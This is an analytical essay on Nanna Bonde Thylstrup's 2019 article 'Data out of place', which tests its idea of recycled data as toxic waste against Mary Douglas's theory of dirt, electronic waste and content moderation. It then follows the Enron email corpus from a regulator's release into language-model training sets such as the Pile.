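# Nanna Bonde Thylstrup's "Data out of place": recycled data as toxic waste

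## What the article argues

Nanna Bonde Thylstrup is a Danish media scholar at the University of Copenhagen who studies the politics and ethics of data, machine learning and digital infrastructure. Her books include *The Politics of Mass Digitization* (2019) and *Uncertain Archives* (2021), according to her 2025 biography on the Monoskop wiki.

In 2019 Thylstrup published "Data out of place: Toxic traces and the politics of recycling" in *Big Data & Society*. The article treats the data people leave behind as a kind of waste, which others recycle and which does damage in the process. The journal is a main outlet for critical data studies. Kitchin's *Critical Data Studies* (2025) uses that name as an umbrella term for scholars who study data itself and ask whose agenda it serves. This account is based on the article's published abstract and later scholarship on it.

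The article appeared midway through Data Wastelands, a project that Thylstrup led at Aarhus University from 2018 to 2020. Many people see digitization as endless accumulation, and the project started from the idea that "plains of data waste" build up as a result. Aarhus University's *Data Wastelands* lists the questions that followed: what cultural logic produces digital waste, who regulates it, and where in the world it lies. The article is more concerned with data that move on to somebody else than with the data that pile up, which are the main subject of the project description.

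### From traces to harm

A digital trace is a record left by something a person does with a digital device or service, whether or not they meant to leave it. Examples include a photograph posted online, the location stamp in the photograph's file, and the line in a server log that shows when a friend opened it. The unplanned records are often called "data exhaust", by analogy with a car, because a service produces them just by running. Companies use data exhaust in many ways, including as training data, the examples from which a machine learning system derives its behaviour. A spelling corrector, for example, can learn from the searches that millions of people mistyped and then retyped correctly.

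Thylstrup's argument begins with the now common talk of digital traces, and her abstract does not mention machine learning. She argues that a culture of traceability has grown out of the belief that people "leak, drop and leave traces" everywhere. Thylstrup, Archer and Ravn (2022) later defined traceability, in *Traceability*, as the ability to trace something or someone. Describing data as something people drop matters because it can make collecting data look like tidying up rather than taking something from them.

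Thylstrup calls this culture "intimately entangled with a socio-economics of data disposability and recycling". Disposability means that people treat the traces as something to discard and forget. Recycling means putting such data to a new use, and the people who do so often have no link to those who produced them. One plausible reading is that disposability makes recycling cheap, because people do not bargain over the price of what they consider rubbish. The abstract names "data capitalism" as the system that does the tracking. This implies that firms collect the value while other people bear the harm, though the abstract does not specify who gains and who loses.

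"Data out of place" also argues that data capitalism "links to social and environmental toxicities", in the form of abuse and environmental pollution, and that these "follow gendered and colonial structures of violence" that already existed.

"Entangled with" and "links to" don't specify whether each step in this chain causes the next, and the last step needs more than an association to count against data recycling in particular.

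### Waste and privacy

Scholars have often theorised the culture of traceability in terms of privacy, and Thylstrup offers waste as another approach. A year later, the legal scholars Bietti and Vatanparast (2020) similarly complained in *Data Waste* that legal writing on data had concentrated on individual privacy and autonomy and paid far less attention to the environment.

An invented case shows why the choice matters. A woman sends an intimate video to her partner. After they separate, he uploads it, and strangers copy it to other sites. Moderators in Manila watch the copies and delete them. Her old phone ends up on a scrapheap abroad.

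Someone who thinks in terms of privacy sees the video as a breach of consent, with a victim, a culprit and a platform that has duties. On this view, the video should come down and the man should answer for it. This leaves out the moderator, because the video is not about the moderator, and the person who breaks up the phone. The waste view includes both and helps explain why deletion so often fails. A moderator's remark that "bad" content keeps "coming back" prompted the research behind Revealing Reality's *Cleaning up in the attention economy* (2022); the same images resurface on another platform, from another user or under different tags.

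But the waste view also misses something central to the case. To the woman, the video was never rubbish. She entrusted it to one person, he betrayed her, and the language of disposal doesn't describe that betrayal well. It is even less useful when no data are misplaced. A police force that tracks a dissident through well-kept phone records, collected for that purpose, is neither discarding nor recycling data. Thylstrup's claim is modest enough to withstand this objection, since she presents the waste frame as a way to "connect to, extend and nuance existing discussions", not as a replacement for them.

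### What "toxic" means

"Toxic" literally means poisonous to bodies and land. Discarded electronics contain lead, cadmium and mercury, and burning the components releases dioxins and polyaromatic hydrocarbons, all of which a laboratory can measure. *The Materiality of Media and Waste* notes these substances in discussing the electronic waste that reaches Nigeria.

People also call abusive language toxic, but there is much less agreement about what the word means in this case. Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie (2023), in *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, traced its use in decisions about what to remove from the internet. They found that academics, companies and governments mostly assume the meaning is obvious, and that the metaphor often helps them avoid the hardest problems of democratic governance. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *What content is "toxic" enough to justify removal?*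 summarises one attempted definition, which treats toxicity as a violation of conversational norms. That is much closer to the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea of dirt as matter out of place than to the toxicity of lead.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier used "toxic" in yet another sense in 2016, when he called data a "toxic asset". He meant that data is a liability to whoever holds it, because a company that stores personal records may have them stolen and then has to deal with the consequences. Thylstrup is concerned with what happens to everyone else. These concerns can conflict, since a firm that hands its old records to another firm and wipes its own disks reduces its liability by recycling data.

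Thylstrup's abstract uses the word "toxicities" for both abuse and environmental pollution. The pairing is suggestive, but each claim needs its own support, because evidence of poisoned soil is irrelevant to whether data recycling spreads abuse, and vice versa.

### Electronic waste and the people who clean the internet

The evidence of poisoning is strong. Wan (2021), in *Laboring in Electronic and Digital Waste Infrastructures*, gathers much of it from Guiyu, a town in Guangdong, China, that was among the world's most notorious dumping grounds for electronics in the 2000s. More than 5,000 family workshops took devices apart there and washed the metal in hydrochloric acid, until the provincial government set up formal plants in 2013. A 2014 study by Shantou University Medical College found high levels of lead in the blood of Guiyu's children. A 2019 study of a former recycling area still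 recommended repairing the soil, almost twenty years on. Wan also mentions cadmium in rice sold in Guangzhou, 400 kilometres away, but does not trace it to Guiyu.

The quantities are much less certain than the poisoning. Van den Eijnden (2023), in *Out of the Bin, into the Open*, writes about Agbogbloshie, a dump near Accra in Ghana where workers burn cables and computers for the copper, and cites a figure of 250,000 tons of illegal imports a year from the documentary *Welcome to Sodom* (2018). As Hoyng (2019) explains in *Aggregations of the opaque*, analysts estimate missing electronic waste by counting whatever tracked disposals don't account for, and campaigners' estimates vary widely. However, an Interpol operation at ports in four European countries found illegal electronic waste in one in three of the containers it inspected.

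Hoyng also raises a difficulty for the first step of Thylstrup's argument. Despite worldwide tracking, devices that record everybody's movements largely disappear from view once their owners throw them out. Hoyng concludes that critics should not start by assuming that datafication covers ever more of the world. The phrase "culture of traceability" can sound like that assumption.

The harm partly follows colonial lines. Guiyu and Agbogbloshie fit the usual account of rich countries dumping waste on poor ones, but Wan points out that Asia now produces a great deal of electronic waste itself and that the waste flows in several directions, including through Hong Kong.

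Wan makes a better case for the colonial claim with content moderators, the workers who decide whether flagged posts stay up. Wan calls the violent, abusive and pornographic material they remove "digital waste". Platforms outsource most of this work to India and the Philippines, where wages are low and many people know English because Britain and the United States once ruled there. This explains how colonial rule helped determine where the work is done, which a map of dumps does not explain. There are exceptions, since moderators also work in Berlin and several American states.

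Moderators in Delhi told the newspaper *Mint* in 2020 that they reviewed up to 6,000 images in a nine-hour day, with at most 4.5 seconds for each. One office had a single therapist for 300 employees. In the documentary *The Cleaners* (2018), moderators in Manila describe reviewing up to 25,000 photographs a day, with a limit of three errors a month before dismissal. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a suit by moderators in the United States. This evidence leaves little doubt that moderators suffer distress, but it comes from interviews, films and journalism, and Wan knew of no public long-term study of their mental health. Neither Wan nor van den Eijnden says much about the gendered half of Thylstrup's claim.

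There is a further gap, and it seems to me more serious for the argument than the exceptions in Berlin.

Moderators remove material rather than reuse it. Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019) likewise describes moderation as the discarding that any system must do to keep going. Guiyu's workshops recycled metal, not data. The research on moderators and scrapyards therefore supports the idea that digital culture has a waste problem that harms some people more than others, but it does not show that data recycling causes the problem.

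### Cause or analogy

Bietti and Vatanparast treat the link between data and pollution as causal. They use "data waste" to mean the carbon emissions, resource extraction and other environmental harm that data-driven infrastructures cause directly or indirectly, and they cite a 2019 estimate that digital technologies produce 4 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. Lucivero and colleagues, in *Data driven unsustainability*, also stress the energy use, waste and emissions of data centres. Servers do use electricity, but the 4 per cent covers all digital technology, and another of Bietti and Vatanparast's examples, bitcoin mining, does not involve recycling anyone's data traces.

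To measure how much of the environmental damage comes from data recycling, someone would have to follow a dataset from collection through transfer and storage to reuse, and count the carbon emitted at each stage. Mersy and Krishnan (2023) call for roughly this kind of accounting in *Toward a Life Cycle Assessment for the Carbon Footprint of Data*. It might show that recycling reduces emissions, because a team that reuses an old dataset need not gather a new one. Well before Thylstrup wrote, computer scientists had presented reuse as a remedy rather than the source of trouble she describes. *The Life and Death of Unwanted Bits* (2011) borrows the waste hierarchy from household refuse and places reducing waste data near the top, followed by reusing them.

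Van den Eijnden takes a position between cause and analogy, arguing that data are related to electronics by synecdoche, in which a part stands for its whole. A metaphor, by contrast, compares two separate things. Data exist only in some material device, so a burning phone in Accra is a late stage in the life of data as well as an image of it. This is a good answer to the view that data are immaterial. It gives less support to the narrower claim about recycling, since the phone would have been burned whether or not anyone had reused the messages on it.

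Abuse is nearly the opposite case. The man who uploads the video harms the woman through the data, and every new copy can harm her again. Cause and effect are clear, and only the word "toxic" is figurative.

### How scholars have used the article

The clearest uses of the article are brief. Bietti and Vatanparast quote its line about gendered and colonial violence in a footnote, next to magazine pieces that compare data centres to landfill, and they kept the note when they revised their essay for the collection *Wastiary* in 2023. They define data waste as the pollution that data infrastructures cause, whereas Thylstrup treats the traces themselves as waste. In *Critical Data Studies Meet Sociology* (2025), Velkova and Johnson list "Thylstrup 2019" among works on how datafication amplifies discrimination, inequalities and "toxicities". The word "toxicities" suggests they mean the article,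 though Thylstrup also published a book in 2019. Wan and van den Eijnden, whose subject is closest to hers, do not cite the article.

The vocabulary is also still unsettled. *GreenZ* (2026), a design framework for software teams, describes "digital waste" as not yet a formalized academic construct and sorts it into eight types. In the same year, Murphy, of University College Dublin, proposed a new field, "Critical Data Waste Studies", to a conference panel on waste in the age of AI. In that proposal, *The Political Ecology of Data Waste*, Murphy lists "digital pollution", "data exhaust", "data spills" and "AI fumes" among the competing terms, and criticises earlier attempts to unify them for staying within the limits of sustainability policy. Murphy takes Ireland's data centres as a case and asks who profits from treating their waste as necessary. This is close to Thylstrup's question about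 unequal harm, but the abstract does not name her. It covers the environmental harm of storing and managing data, but not abuse, the other half of her "toxicities".

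## "Matter out of place" and whether it describes waste

The title "Data out of place" echoes "matter out of place", Mary Douglas's definition of dirt in *Purity and Danger* (1966). Thylstrup's abstract does not name Douglas, but a paper she wrote a year later with the computer scientist Zeerak Talat openly uses Douglas's vocabulary. Douglas's definition fits a theory of waste poorly, because she did not think rubbish was still dirt once it was on the heap.

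### An old definition

Douglas sets disease and hygiene aside. She writes that what remains of the notion of dirt is matter out of place, which implies "a set of ordered relations and a contravention of that order". The philosopher Joren Peeters (2025) quotes her examples in *Is Waste Really Dirt?*. Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but it is dirty to put them on the dining table or to put cooking utensils in the bedroom. The shoe is the same on the floor and on the table, so its dirtiness must come from the way a household sorts its things. Douglas uses the term "pollution behaviour" for the reaction of condemning whatever is likely to "confuse or contradict cherished classifications".

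Douglas rightly called the definition old. The geographer Max Liboiron tells its history in Discard Studies' *Waste is not "matter out of place"* (2019), drawing on Douglas's biographer Richard Fardon. In 1852 Lord Palmerston, later the British prime minister, told an audience he had heard that dirt was "nothing but a thing in a wrong place". Freud used a version of the phrase in 1908. In 1968 a student told Douglas that he had seen the phrase on rubbish bins near Hampstead Heath, and she thought he was accusing her of stealing it from a bin.

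Palmerston was arguing for recycling. He wanted farmers to spread dirt from the towns on their fields, which would save them the cost of imported guano. He thought useful material was in the wrong place wherever it lay idle. Similarly, someone who describes data exhaust as an untapped resource would consider data "out of place" until somebody recycled them. Thylstrup worries instead that recycling is what puts data out of place.

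### One email in three places

Applying Douglas's definition to data requires naming an order, finding a breach of it, and seeing whether anybody condemns the thing that breaches it. Suppose a clerk emails a friend at work to say that she has started treatment for depression. The message is in the friend's mailbox, where she meant it to be, and it is not dirt to either of them. Their employer might object if it wants work accounts used only for business, so more than one order already applies to the message.

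When the friend deletes the message, it moves to the deleted folder and becomes data waste, meaning data that people treat as discarded, leaked or left over from the purpose for which it was made. It still isn't dirt, because the folder exists to hold rejected messages, so the message contradicts no classification by being there.

Then the company's whole archive becomes public, as Enron's did, and strangers read the email. This breaches the clerk's idea of who may share a confidence, but a breach alone doesn't make the email dirt. As Fardon points out, not all matter out of place is dirt. A stolen ring is out of place, for example, but its owner doesn't find it dirty. The ring is still plainly hers, whereas the email blurs the distinction between private and public, because its contents are private but anyone can read them. Douglas had this kind of confusion in mind, so of the three cases,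 the published email fits her idea of dirt by far the best.

But it is dirt only to the clerk and to people who share her sense of privacy. The official who released the archive sees a public record, and a researcher who downloads it sees a neatly filed dataset.

"Place" is also hard to apply to data. Shoes are either on the floor or on the table, but an email can be published while the original stays in the mailbox. Publication changes who has access to it. If "out of place" means that the wrong people have access, the complaint is very close to the privacy complaint that Thylstrup hoped to extend. Douglas helps explain the shame or disgust that goes with such a breach, but the wrong itself is familiar.

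### Rubbish in its proper heap

Liboiron's objection starts from a later passage of *Purity and Danger*, where Douglas writes that rubbish is not dangerous because it "clearly belongs in a defined place", the rubbish heap. Liboiron adds that even trash outside the bin still has a place where it belongs. Yet scholars keep calling waste "matter out of place" and citing Douglas for it. Liboiron found more than 24,000 published uses of the phrase by April 2019, about half of which predate Douglas's book.

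Liboiron also argues more broadly that dirt is whatever threatens a system of power, and that the system's defenders try to eradicate it rather than just tidy it up. But much pollution helps keep the existing order going, and Liboiron calls this pollution "anti-dirt". For example, chronic low levels of arsenic in water interfere with the reproduction of fish, but a state that tolerates these levels allows mining companies to keep storing their tailings in open mounds.

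Litter has a similar history. When disposable cans and bottles were new, they turned up in ditches and in the stomachs of cows, and public concern briefly threatened the industry that made them. Beverage and packaging companies responded with Keep America Beautiful, a campaign that blamed the people who dropped the litter, while production continued.

Douglas's text doesn't support the larger claim. Right after the definition, she gives the example of shoes on a dining table, which don't threaten anyone's power. But Douglas herself makes the point about the rubbish heap, so Liboiron's objection doesn't depend on the stricter reading.

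Some recycled data are exactly where companies in the data economy intend them to be, which seriously weakens the idea of data waste as dirt, or "matter out of place". A shopping site may log every click, keep the logs and sell them to an advertiser, under terms that the customer accepted. None of this violates the company's own system of order. Peeters similarly argues that producers of manufactured goods plan for much of what they sell to become waste, so the waste is hardly an anomaly. A company that records clicks because it expects to sell them is likewise producing its "exhaust" on purpose.

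As with the litter campaign, saying that people "drop" digital traces suggests they should drop fewer, by checking their settings, and shifts attention away from the company that built the site to record them. By Liboiron's strict measure, Facebook's internal moderation rules would be a better example of data dirt, because their leak to the press let outsiders inspect how the company sorts content.

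The customer can still object that her clicks are out of place, because in her own order, browsing for a cot is nobody else's business. The company has a different order, so calling the data "out of place" takes her side without giving a reason. The reason has to come from something else, such as a broken promise or a consent form that nobody could be expected to read.

These objections weaken Thylstrup's title more than her argument. Her claim about existing structures of violence is close to Liboiron's account of pollution as maintaining an order, so "Data in place" would have suited her claim better.

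### Peeters's broken iPod

Peeters accepts that waste is not dirt, but denies that this makes the concept useless. Peeters's example is an iPod Touch, bought in 2012 and later found in a drawer with a cracked screen and outdated software. When Peeters dropped it in a recycling company's collection bin at the supermarket, it was rubbish, something valueless to get rid of. It also contains toxic metals such as mercury, so European law puts boundaries around its disposal, as people do with dirt. An exporter may see it as a resource, something like compost, and ship it abroad to workers who burn it for its metals.

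Peeters argues that none of these ways of understanding the iPod is complete, but each leads people to put it somewhere different. Similarly, calling sand on the kitchen floor dirt does not capture everything about sand, but it explains why the sand is now outside the front door. Peeters would have scholars ask what happens when people treat waste as dirt, rather than whether it really is dirt.

This applies quite well to data. A company with ten-year-old customer records can forget them on a disk, lock them away and schedule their deletion, or sell them. What happens to the same records depends on whether the staff think of them as rubbish, a danger or a resource.

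The best support for Peeters may be data cleaning, which removes errors and clutter from a dataset before use. *What is dirt*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives a parallel from physical dirt. Some rare-book librarians remove stains and dust from old volumes, while others leave grains of pollen and sand because these can hold clues to where a book came from and who handled it. Whether a stain is a blemish or patina depends on what kind of object the librarian takes the book to be. In the same way, a programmer who wants samples of English prose will strip the signatures and quoted replies from a company's emails, but a historian of the company would want them kept.

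People do treat data as dirt when they reject outliers, the values that lie far from the rest of a dataset. It is often unclear whether an outlier is a recording error or represents a real but unusual person. Thylstrup (2024), in *The Entanglements, Experiments, and Uncertainties of Algorithmic Regimes*, cites Catherine D'Ignazio's warning that rejecting outliers as errors tends to reproduce discrimination by gender and race.

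Peeters defends the concept as a way of studying how people handle data, but I don't think this defence supports the claim that recycled data are out of place. Thylstrup is worried about the data people carry into new uses, whereas cleaning concerns what they throw out of a dataset. A customer record also differs from the iPod, which contains mercury that is poisonous whatever anybody thinks of it, so treating it as dangerous is correct as well as influential. Peeters takes the frequent repetition of Douglas's phrase as a sign that the idea of dirt shapes how people deal with waste, but most of the repetition Peeters documents comes from waste scholars, so it is poor evidence of what happens in a company's data centre.

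### Toxic for whom?

Douglas's idea fits content moderation much better, because moderation has a written classification and people whose job is to reject whatever violates it. The classification also keeps changing. An essay on moderators in Discard Studies traces Facebook's rules from about 2012, when they filled one page and banned little more than nudity, Hitler and anything that made the moderator feel bad. The rules grew to at least fifty pages as cases that did not fit kept turning up.

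Facebook modelled its rules on American anti-discrimination law, which covers race and gender but not age in the same way. Under these rules, racist posts about Black children stayed up while posts derogatory to men came down. The company reasoned that "children" modified "Black", so the posts fell outside the protected groups. Moderators also have to name the right rule as well as make the right decision. A moderator who deletes an execution video under the wrong heading loses points for accuracy.

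Thylstrup and Talat developed the connection in their 2020 paper, *Detecting 'Dirt' and 'Toxicity': Rethinking Content Moderation as Pollution Behaviour*. Thylstrup restated part of its argument in 2024, writing that software that detects "toxic" posts often fails because the norms it depends on change. People can come to see a practice they once accepted as harmful, and what is taboo in one community may be ordinary in another. On this view, toxicity depends less on the essential nature of an expression than on the properties people attach to it.

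Talat puts more weight on who labels something "dirty". The doctoral thesis *It ain't all good* (2021) describes moderation as a filter that maintains a "sanitised environment", and finds that automated systems centre some people's experiences at the expense of others, who are often already marginalised. In the slides for a 2023 talk, *All that Glitters ain't Gold*, Talat asks who can determine what is "dirty" and answers, "Those who impose structure on others".

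*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) supports this with data from 16,221 people in the United States. It compares what different groups, by gender, race and sexual orientation, want moderators to remove, then estimates how removals chosen by differently composed pools of people change the toxicity each group perceives. In these estimates, unrepresentative pools protect some groups better than others.

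As a remedy, Thylstrup proposes that the people who run such systems keep aligning them with movements for social and digital justice. That would change who does the classifying but wouldn't remove the problem, because movements disagree and somebody has to choose among them.

Gibson and colleagues object to the word "toxic". Their research draws partly on interviews with volunteers who moderate Facebook groups, and Iyer (2024) summarises the results in *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation*. The moderators had no consistent definition of "toxic", which could describe an exchange, a person or a whole group. A moderator from Mexico associated the word with masculinity, and another knew it only from talk about romantic relationships. Some could not explain their decisions beyond a sense that certain posts "will go bad", and calling those posts toxic made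 their hunches sound more clinical than they were.

The word "toxic" is also useful to companies. A platform that diagnoses toxicity appears to be treating a problem, so people are less likely to ask whether it helped cause it. Google's Jigsaw unit defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that may make someone leave a discussion, asked people to rate example posts, and trained software on the ratings. The software's scores look like measurements, but they are based on the raters' opinions about what is unreasonable.

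This criticism also applies to Thylstrup, because her title and subtitle suggest different ideas of waste. Calling data "out of place" raises the question of whose order they offend, while "toxic traces" suggests a harm that stays with data wherever they go, as lead stays poisonous in a correctly labelled drum. Douglas sets disease aside to reach her definition, so it cannot establish harm of that kind. The execution video can traumatise the moderator who has to watch it even when it is in the moderation queue, where Facebook's system is supposed to send it.

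## The Enron emails: from evidence to training data

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in 2001 after years of fraudulent accounting. The following year the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) investigated whether Enron and other traders had manipulated California's power market during the blackouts of 2000 and 2001. It later published the emails from the investigation, and computer scientists turned part of them into the Enron corpus. Thylstrup's abstract does not mention Enron, but the emails are a clear case of data recycling, because FERC wanted them as evidence and most people since have used them as samples of ordinary written English.

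### A private note

In November 2001, an Enron employee received a note at work about a private matter, sent from someone's personal webmail account. The employee replied with one word, and the mail program included the original note below, with its sender's name and address. Neither person was among the executives whom courts later convicted. Anyone can still read the exchange on the dataset-sharing platform Hugging Face, in a copy of the Pile, a collection of text that developers use to train language models.

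At this first stage, the two of them chose what to write and whom to send it to. The sender used a personal account, but the note still ended up in the archive because the other person was reading mail at work. A personal account was therefore not enough to keep the note private, although a listener suggested this precaution after the podcast 99% Invisible broadcast a report on the emails by the journalist Dan Bobkoff. The listener commented that staff who wanted privacy should have used their personal accounts.

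### How the emails became public

Accounts differ on who took the emails from Enron. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) say that the Department of Justice originally collected them and that Joe Bartling collated them over two weeks in May 2002. In Fox News' *You've Got Trouble*, the legal analyst Andrew Napolitano said that FERC asked for the company's hard drives and Enron handed them over without a subpoena. By his account, FERC then gave Enron, but not the people who wrote the emails, ten days to object to publication, and Enron did not object.

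FERC released the emails in March 2003, about 1.6 million of them by Napolitano's count. Hemminger (2005), in *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron*, calls the release "an unusual move". Pat Wood, a FERC commissioner at the time, told Bobkoff that 95 per cent of the emails contained nothing the investigators cared about. He was angry with Enron, wanted transparency, and thought outsiders might find something his staff had missed; privacy was "not front and center".

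Within weeks FERC took the emails offline and invited requests for removal. FERC (2003) warned that it would not act on general concerns, and that each request had to include enough detail for staff to locate the document. The sender of the private note would have had to learn that a copy was in someone else's mailbox, then find it among more than a million others.

FERC staff put back whatever nobody had flagged. The commission ruled on the rest in three orders, according to its *Order on Rehearing* of November 2003 and another *Order on Rehearing* (2004).

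| Date of order | Documents cleared for re-release | Documents removed for good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2003 | 12,057 | 5,128 |
| December 2003 | 52,828 | 15,806 |
| March 2004 | 30,727 | 8,151 |

FERC removed 29,085 documents, a little under a quarter of those it ruled on. Enron had let the first release go ahead, but now asked for a rehearing. According to FERC's *Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004), Enron's request succeeded for documents containing personal information.

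FERC removed the documents on the grounds that they did not relate to the investigation. The first batch included social security numbers, home telephone numbers, staff evaluations and personal photographs, but also spam. By Wood's estimate, FERC would have removed about 95 per cent of the emails if it had applied the same test to the whole archive. Instead, it left the people in the emails to find the irrelevant ones, and the private note stayed in the archive.

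### What the researchers cleaned

Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, bought the emails, for $10,000 according to Bobkoff. Melinda Gervasio and others at the research institute SRI repaired the files, which were in poor condition, for CALO, a project to build a software assistant. William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University then put them online. The Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015) quotes Cohen's description, which says that the dataset has no attachments and that some messages were removed at the request of affected employees. People who had written the emails thus had another chance to object, if they knew the dataset existed.

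The best-known figures for the cleaning come from Klimt and Yang's *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (2004). They reduced the corpus from 619,446 messages to 200,399, still from 158 users, by deleting folders such as "all_documents" and "discussion_threads". Software had generated these folders, and they were full of duplicates, so they would have been misleading in a study of how people sort their mail. The folders were dirt in Douglas's sense because they confused a classification. This kind of cleaning had no reason to remove private messages, which didn't interfere with the classification.

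The cleaned corpus also kept deleted mail. Its largest thread consists of 1,124 nearly identical messages demanding that Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, donate the proceeds of his stock sales, all of them in his "Deleted Items" folder. Klimt and Yang took them for spam, but the subject line reads more like that of a protest campaign. If it was one, hundreds of people who never worked for Enron may be in the corpus because they complained about the company.

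Other versions have different totals. *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (Berry, Browne and Signer, 2007) gives 517,431 messages for Cohen's version. The number of mailboxes fell from 158 to 150 in the CALO version, although nobody withdrew. Eight of the names were duplicates or misspellings, according to EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset*.

### What stayed in

Bobkoff found divorces, affairs and daycare arrangements in the emails. In one series, a husband and wife who both worked at Enron write to each other as their marriage ends.

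Removing such material has been slow. Lawyers and software firms had long used another version of the archive, from the standards organisation EDRM, to test tools that search for evidence. *Lessons from EDRM/FERC/Enron data privacy breaches* (2013) reported that social security numbers were still in circulation, and that employees and their dependants may never have known. In the same month, EDRM and the software company Nuix removed more than 10,000 items containing private, health or financial information, according to *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set* (Dissent, 2013). EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* states that EDRM has withdrawn its two earlier versions. These changes do not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and Cohen's version has a separate history.

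There is less evidence that publication hurt people than the emails' contents might suggest. Mitchell Taylor, a former managing director, told Bobkoff that his emails had never caused him trouble, as far as he knew. The husband from the divorce said he wasn't angry, but he declined an interview. Two men who answered a journalist are a poor sample of everyone in the archive. Wood still has regrets. He said he would publish many of the emails again, but would take far more care to remove personal material, and he called himself "a huge accomplice" in a breach of privacy.

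### Filing, spam and networks

In *The Enron Corpus* (2004), Klimt and Yang used the emails to test software that predicts which folder a person will put a message in. Others have used them to train spam filters. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) still uses a set of 33,716 Enron emails labeled as spam or legitimate mail.

A third use is social network analysis, which draws each address as a dot and each exchange as a line. WAC Clearinghouse's *About the Corpus* lists several such studies from 2005 onwards. PJ Lamberson, who teaches the method at UCLA, told Bobkoff's team that Enron's illicit projects look like a tight ball with a few spikes, because a small core of people kept the information to themselves. But this pattern comes from one company whose crimes were already known, and plenty of innocent projects are confidential too.

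Linguists had seldom had anything like the Enron emails. Owen Rambow, who has used them to study how people express power, said that researchers had mostly worked with newspapers or with students playing games in a laboratory. He relied on the fact that employees had been given the chance to withdraw messages, but began to doubt the process when the first email in one release was very personal.

The artists Sam Lavigne and Tega Brain made the people behind the data harder to ignore with their 2016 work *The Good Life*, which sends subscribers 225,000 Enron emails in chronological order over seven years. Lavigne subscribed himself, and his spam filter caught some of the emails. The New Museum's *Sam Lavigne and Tega Brain* quotes the artists' complaint that a dataset by "mostly white male corporate criminals" now affects everybody's life. Their worry about whose language trains software is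 fair, since the mailboxes belonged mostly to senior managers at one company, but the word "criminals" is unfair because courts convicted only a small minority of the people in the corpus.

### Into language models

The emails became training data for large language models through the Pile, a collection that the volunteer research group EleutherAI assembled in 2020 from 22 sources. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile* that they included the emails because email was typically missing from the other sources. The 517,401 Enron documents make up 0.14 per cent of the Pile by weight. Each appears about twice in one full pass through the collection.

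Gao and colleagues extracted only the body of each email. This removed the header of the employee's reply to the private note. But the mail program had pasted the original note's header into the body of the reply, so the name and address of the note's sender went into the Pile, along with the employee's address. The same happens with any reply that quotes an earlier message with its header.

Models probably did learn something about email from the Enron messages. Gao and colleagues trained models of the same size on different collections, then measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of Enron email held back from training. The model trained on the Pile needed 0.83 bits, compared with 1.05 for the one trained on raw web pages and 1.33 for the one trained on filtered web pages. Some of the advantage may come from repetition, because the team removed exact copies of the held-back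 emails from the training set but not replies that quoted them.

Biderman and colleagues list GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Jurassic-1 among the models trained on the Pile. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) confirms that the Pythia models, which researchers use to study how training works, were also trained on it. This doesn't establish whether such models can reveal personal data. Many developers no longer disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many current models have learned from the emails.

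Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the emails had no chance to consent to their inclusion, but write that these people knew the government had collected the emails. It is doubtful that someone who wrote to an Enron employee from outside the company knew this. Biderman and colleagues add that nobody notified the people whose data are in the Pile or gave them a way to revoke consent. They defend this by saying that everything in the Pile was already widely available. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of exposing a secret, but each new copy makes a later withdrawal, like EDRM's, less effective.

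Researchers are still finding new uses for the emails. *EnronQA* (Ryan, 2025) turns 103,638 of them into 528,304 question-and-answer pairs to test systems that look things up in private documents. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026) uses 1,020 pairs of messages and replies to study how models can write to different contacts on a user's behalf.

Two papers from 2026 differ on what public release permits. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* treats the emails as suitable because they are free and have no restrictive licence, although its purpose is to help search engines protect personal information. *EmailBench*, a test for AI agents that handle office email, holds that public availability alone does not establish permission. Its messages are synthetic, but it keeps the real names, addresses and roles of Enron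 staff.

### The case for reuse

Researchers have little real email to study because people don't want strangers to read their messages. Before the Enron corpus, they mostly tested their software on their own mail, with one to five people's messages at a time, and nobody else could check the results. A shared collection lets different groups repeat an experiment and compare methods on the same messages. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) makes this case but also notes that the people in the Enron corpus never gave informed consent. Of the few similar collections, one is no longer public, and another, Avocado, contains about two million items from a defunct technology company.

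This is a strong argument for having some shared corpus of email, but a weaker one for keeping every message in this one. Researchers can study filing or spam without emails about a couple's divorce or anybody's social security number. The corpus is also becoming less valuable as it ages. EDRM's *Still on Dial-Up* calls it a dinosaur and urges legal technology firms to stop testing modern software on it.

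Demand for real correspondence has created a market for it. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* describes how startups that close down now sell their staff's emails and chat messages to AI developers. According to Futurism's *Whale Fall*, one broker handled nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for the founders. The average of a little over $10,000 a deal is about what MIT paid for Enron's emails. The broker supposedly anonymises the data first.

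### Two kinds of collapse

Developers who run short of human text can train models on text that other models have written. This risks model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. A model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones. If each new model trains on the previous one's output, rare cases gradually disappear and errors build up. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM (2025) warned that minorities could vanish from the data this way, but added that few people had studied it. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping human text in the training data.

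Zac Zimmer, a literary scholar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argues in *Outlier and collapse* (2026), published in the same journal as Thylstrup's article, that Enron's collapse resembles the one that threatens AI models. Zimmer describes a collapsing model as "poisoned by its own projection of reality", and says the same of Enron.

The Enron corpus was among the first very large collections of everyday language for machine learning, and anyone can trace it from FERC to the Pile and into particular models. The emails make up very little of the Pile, however, so their link to those models is weak.

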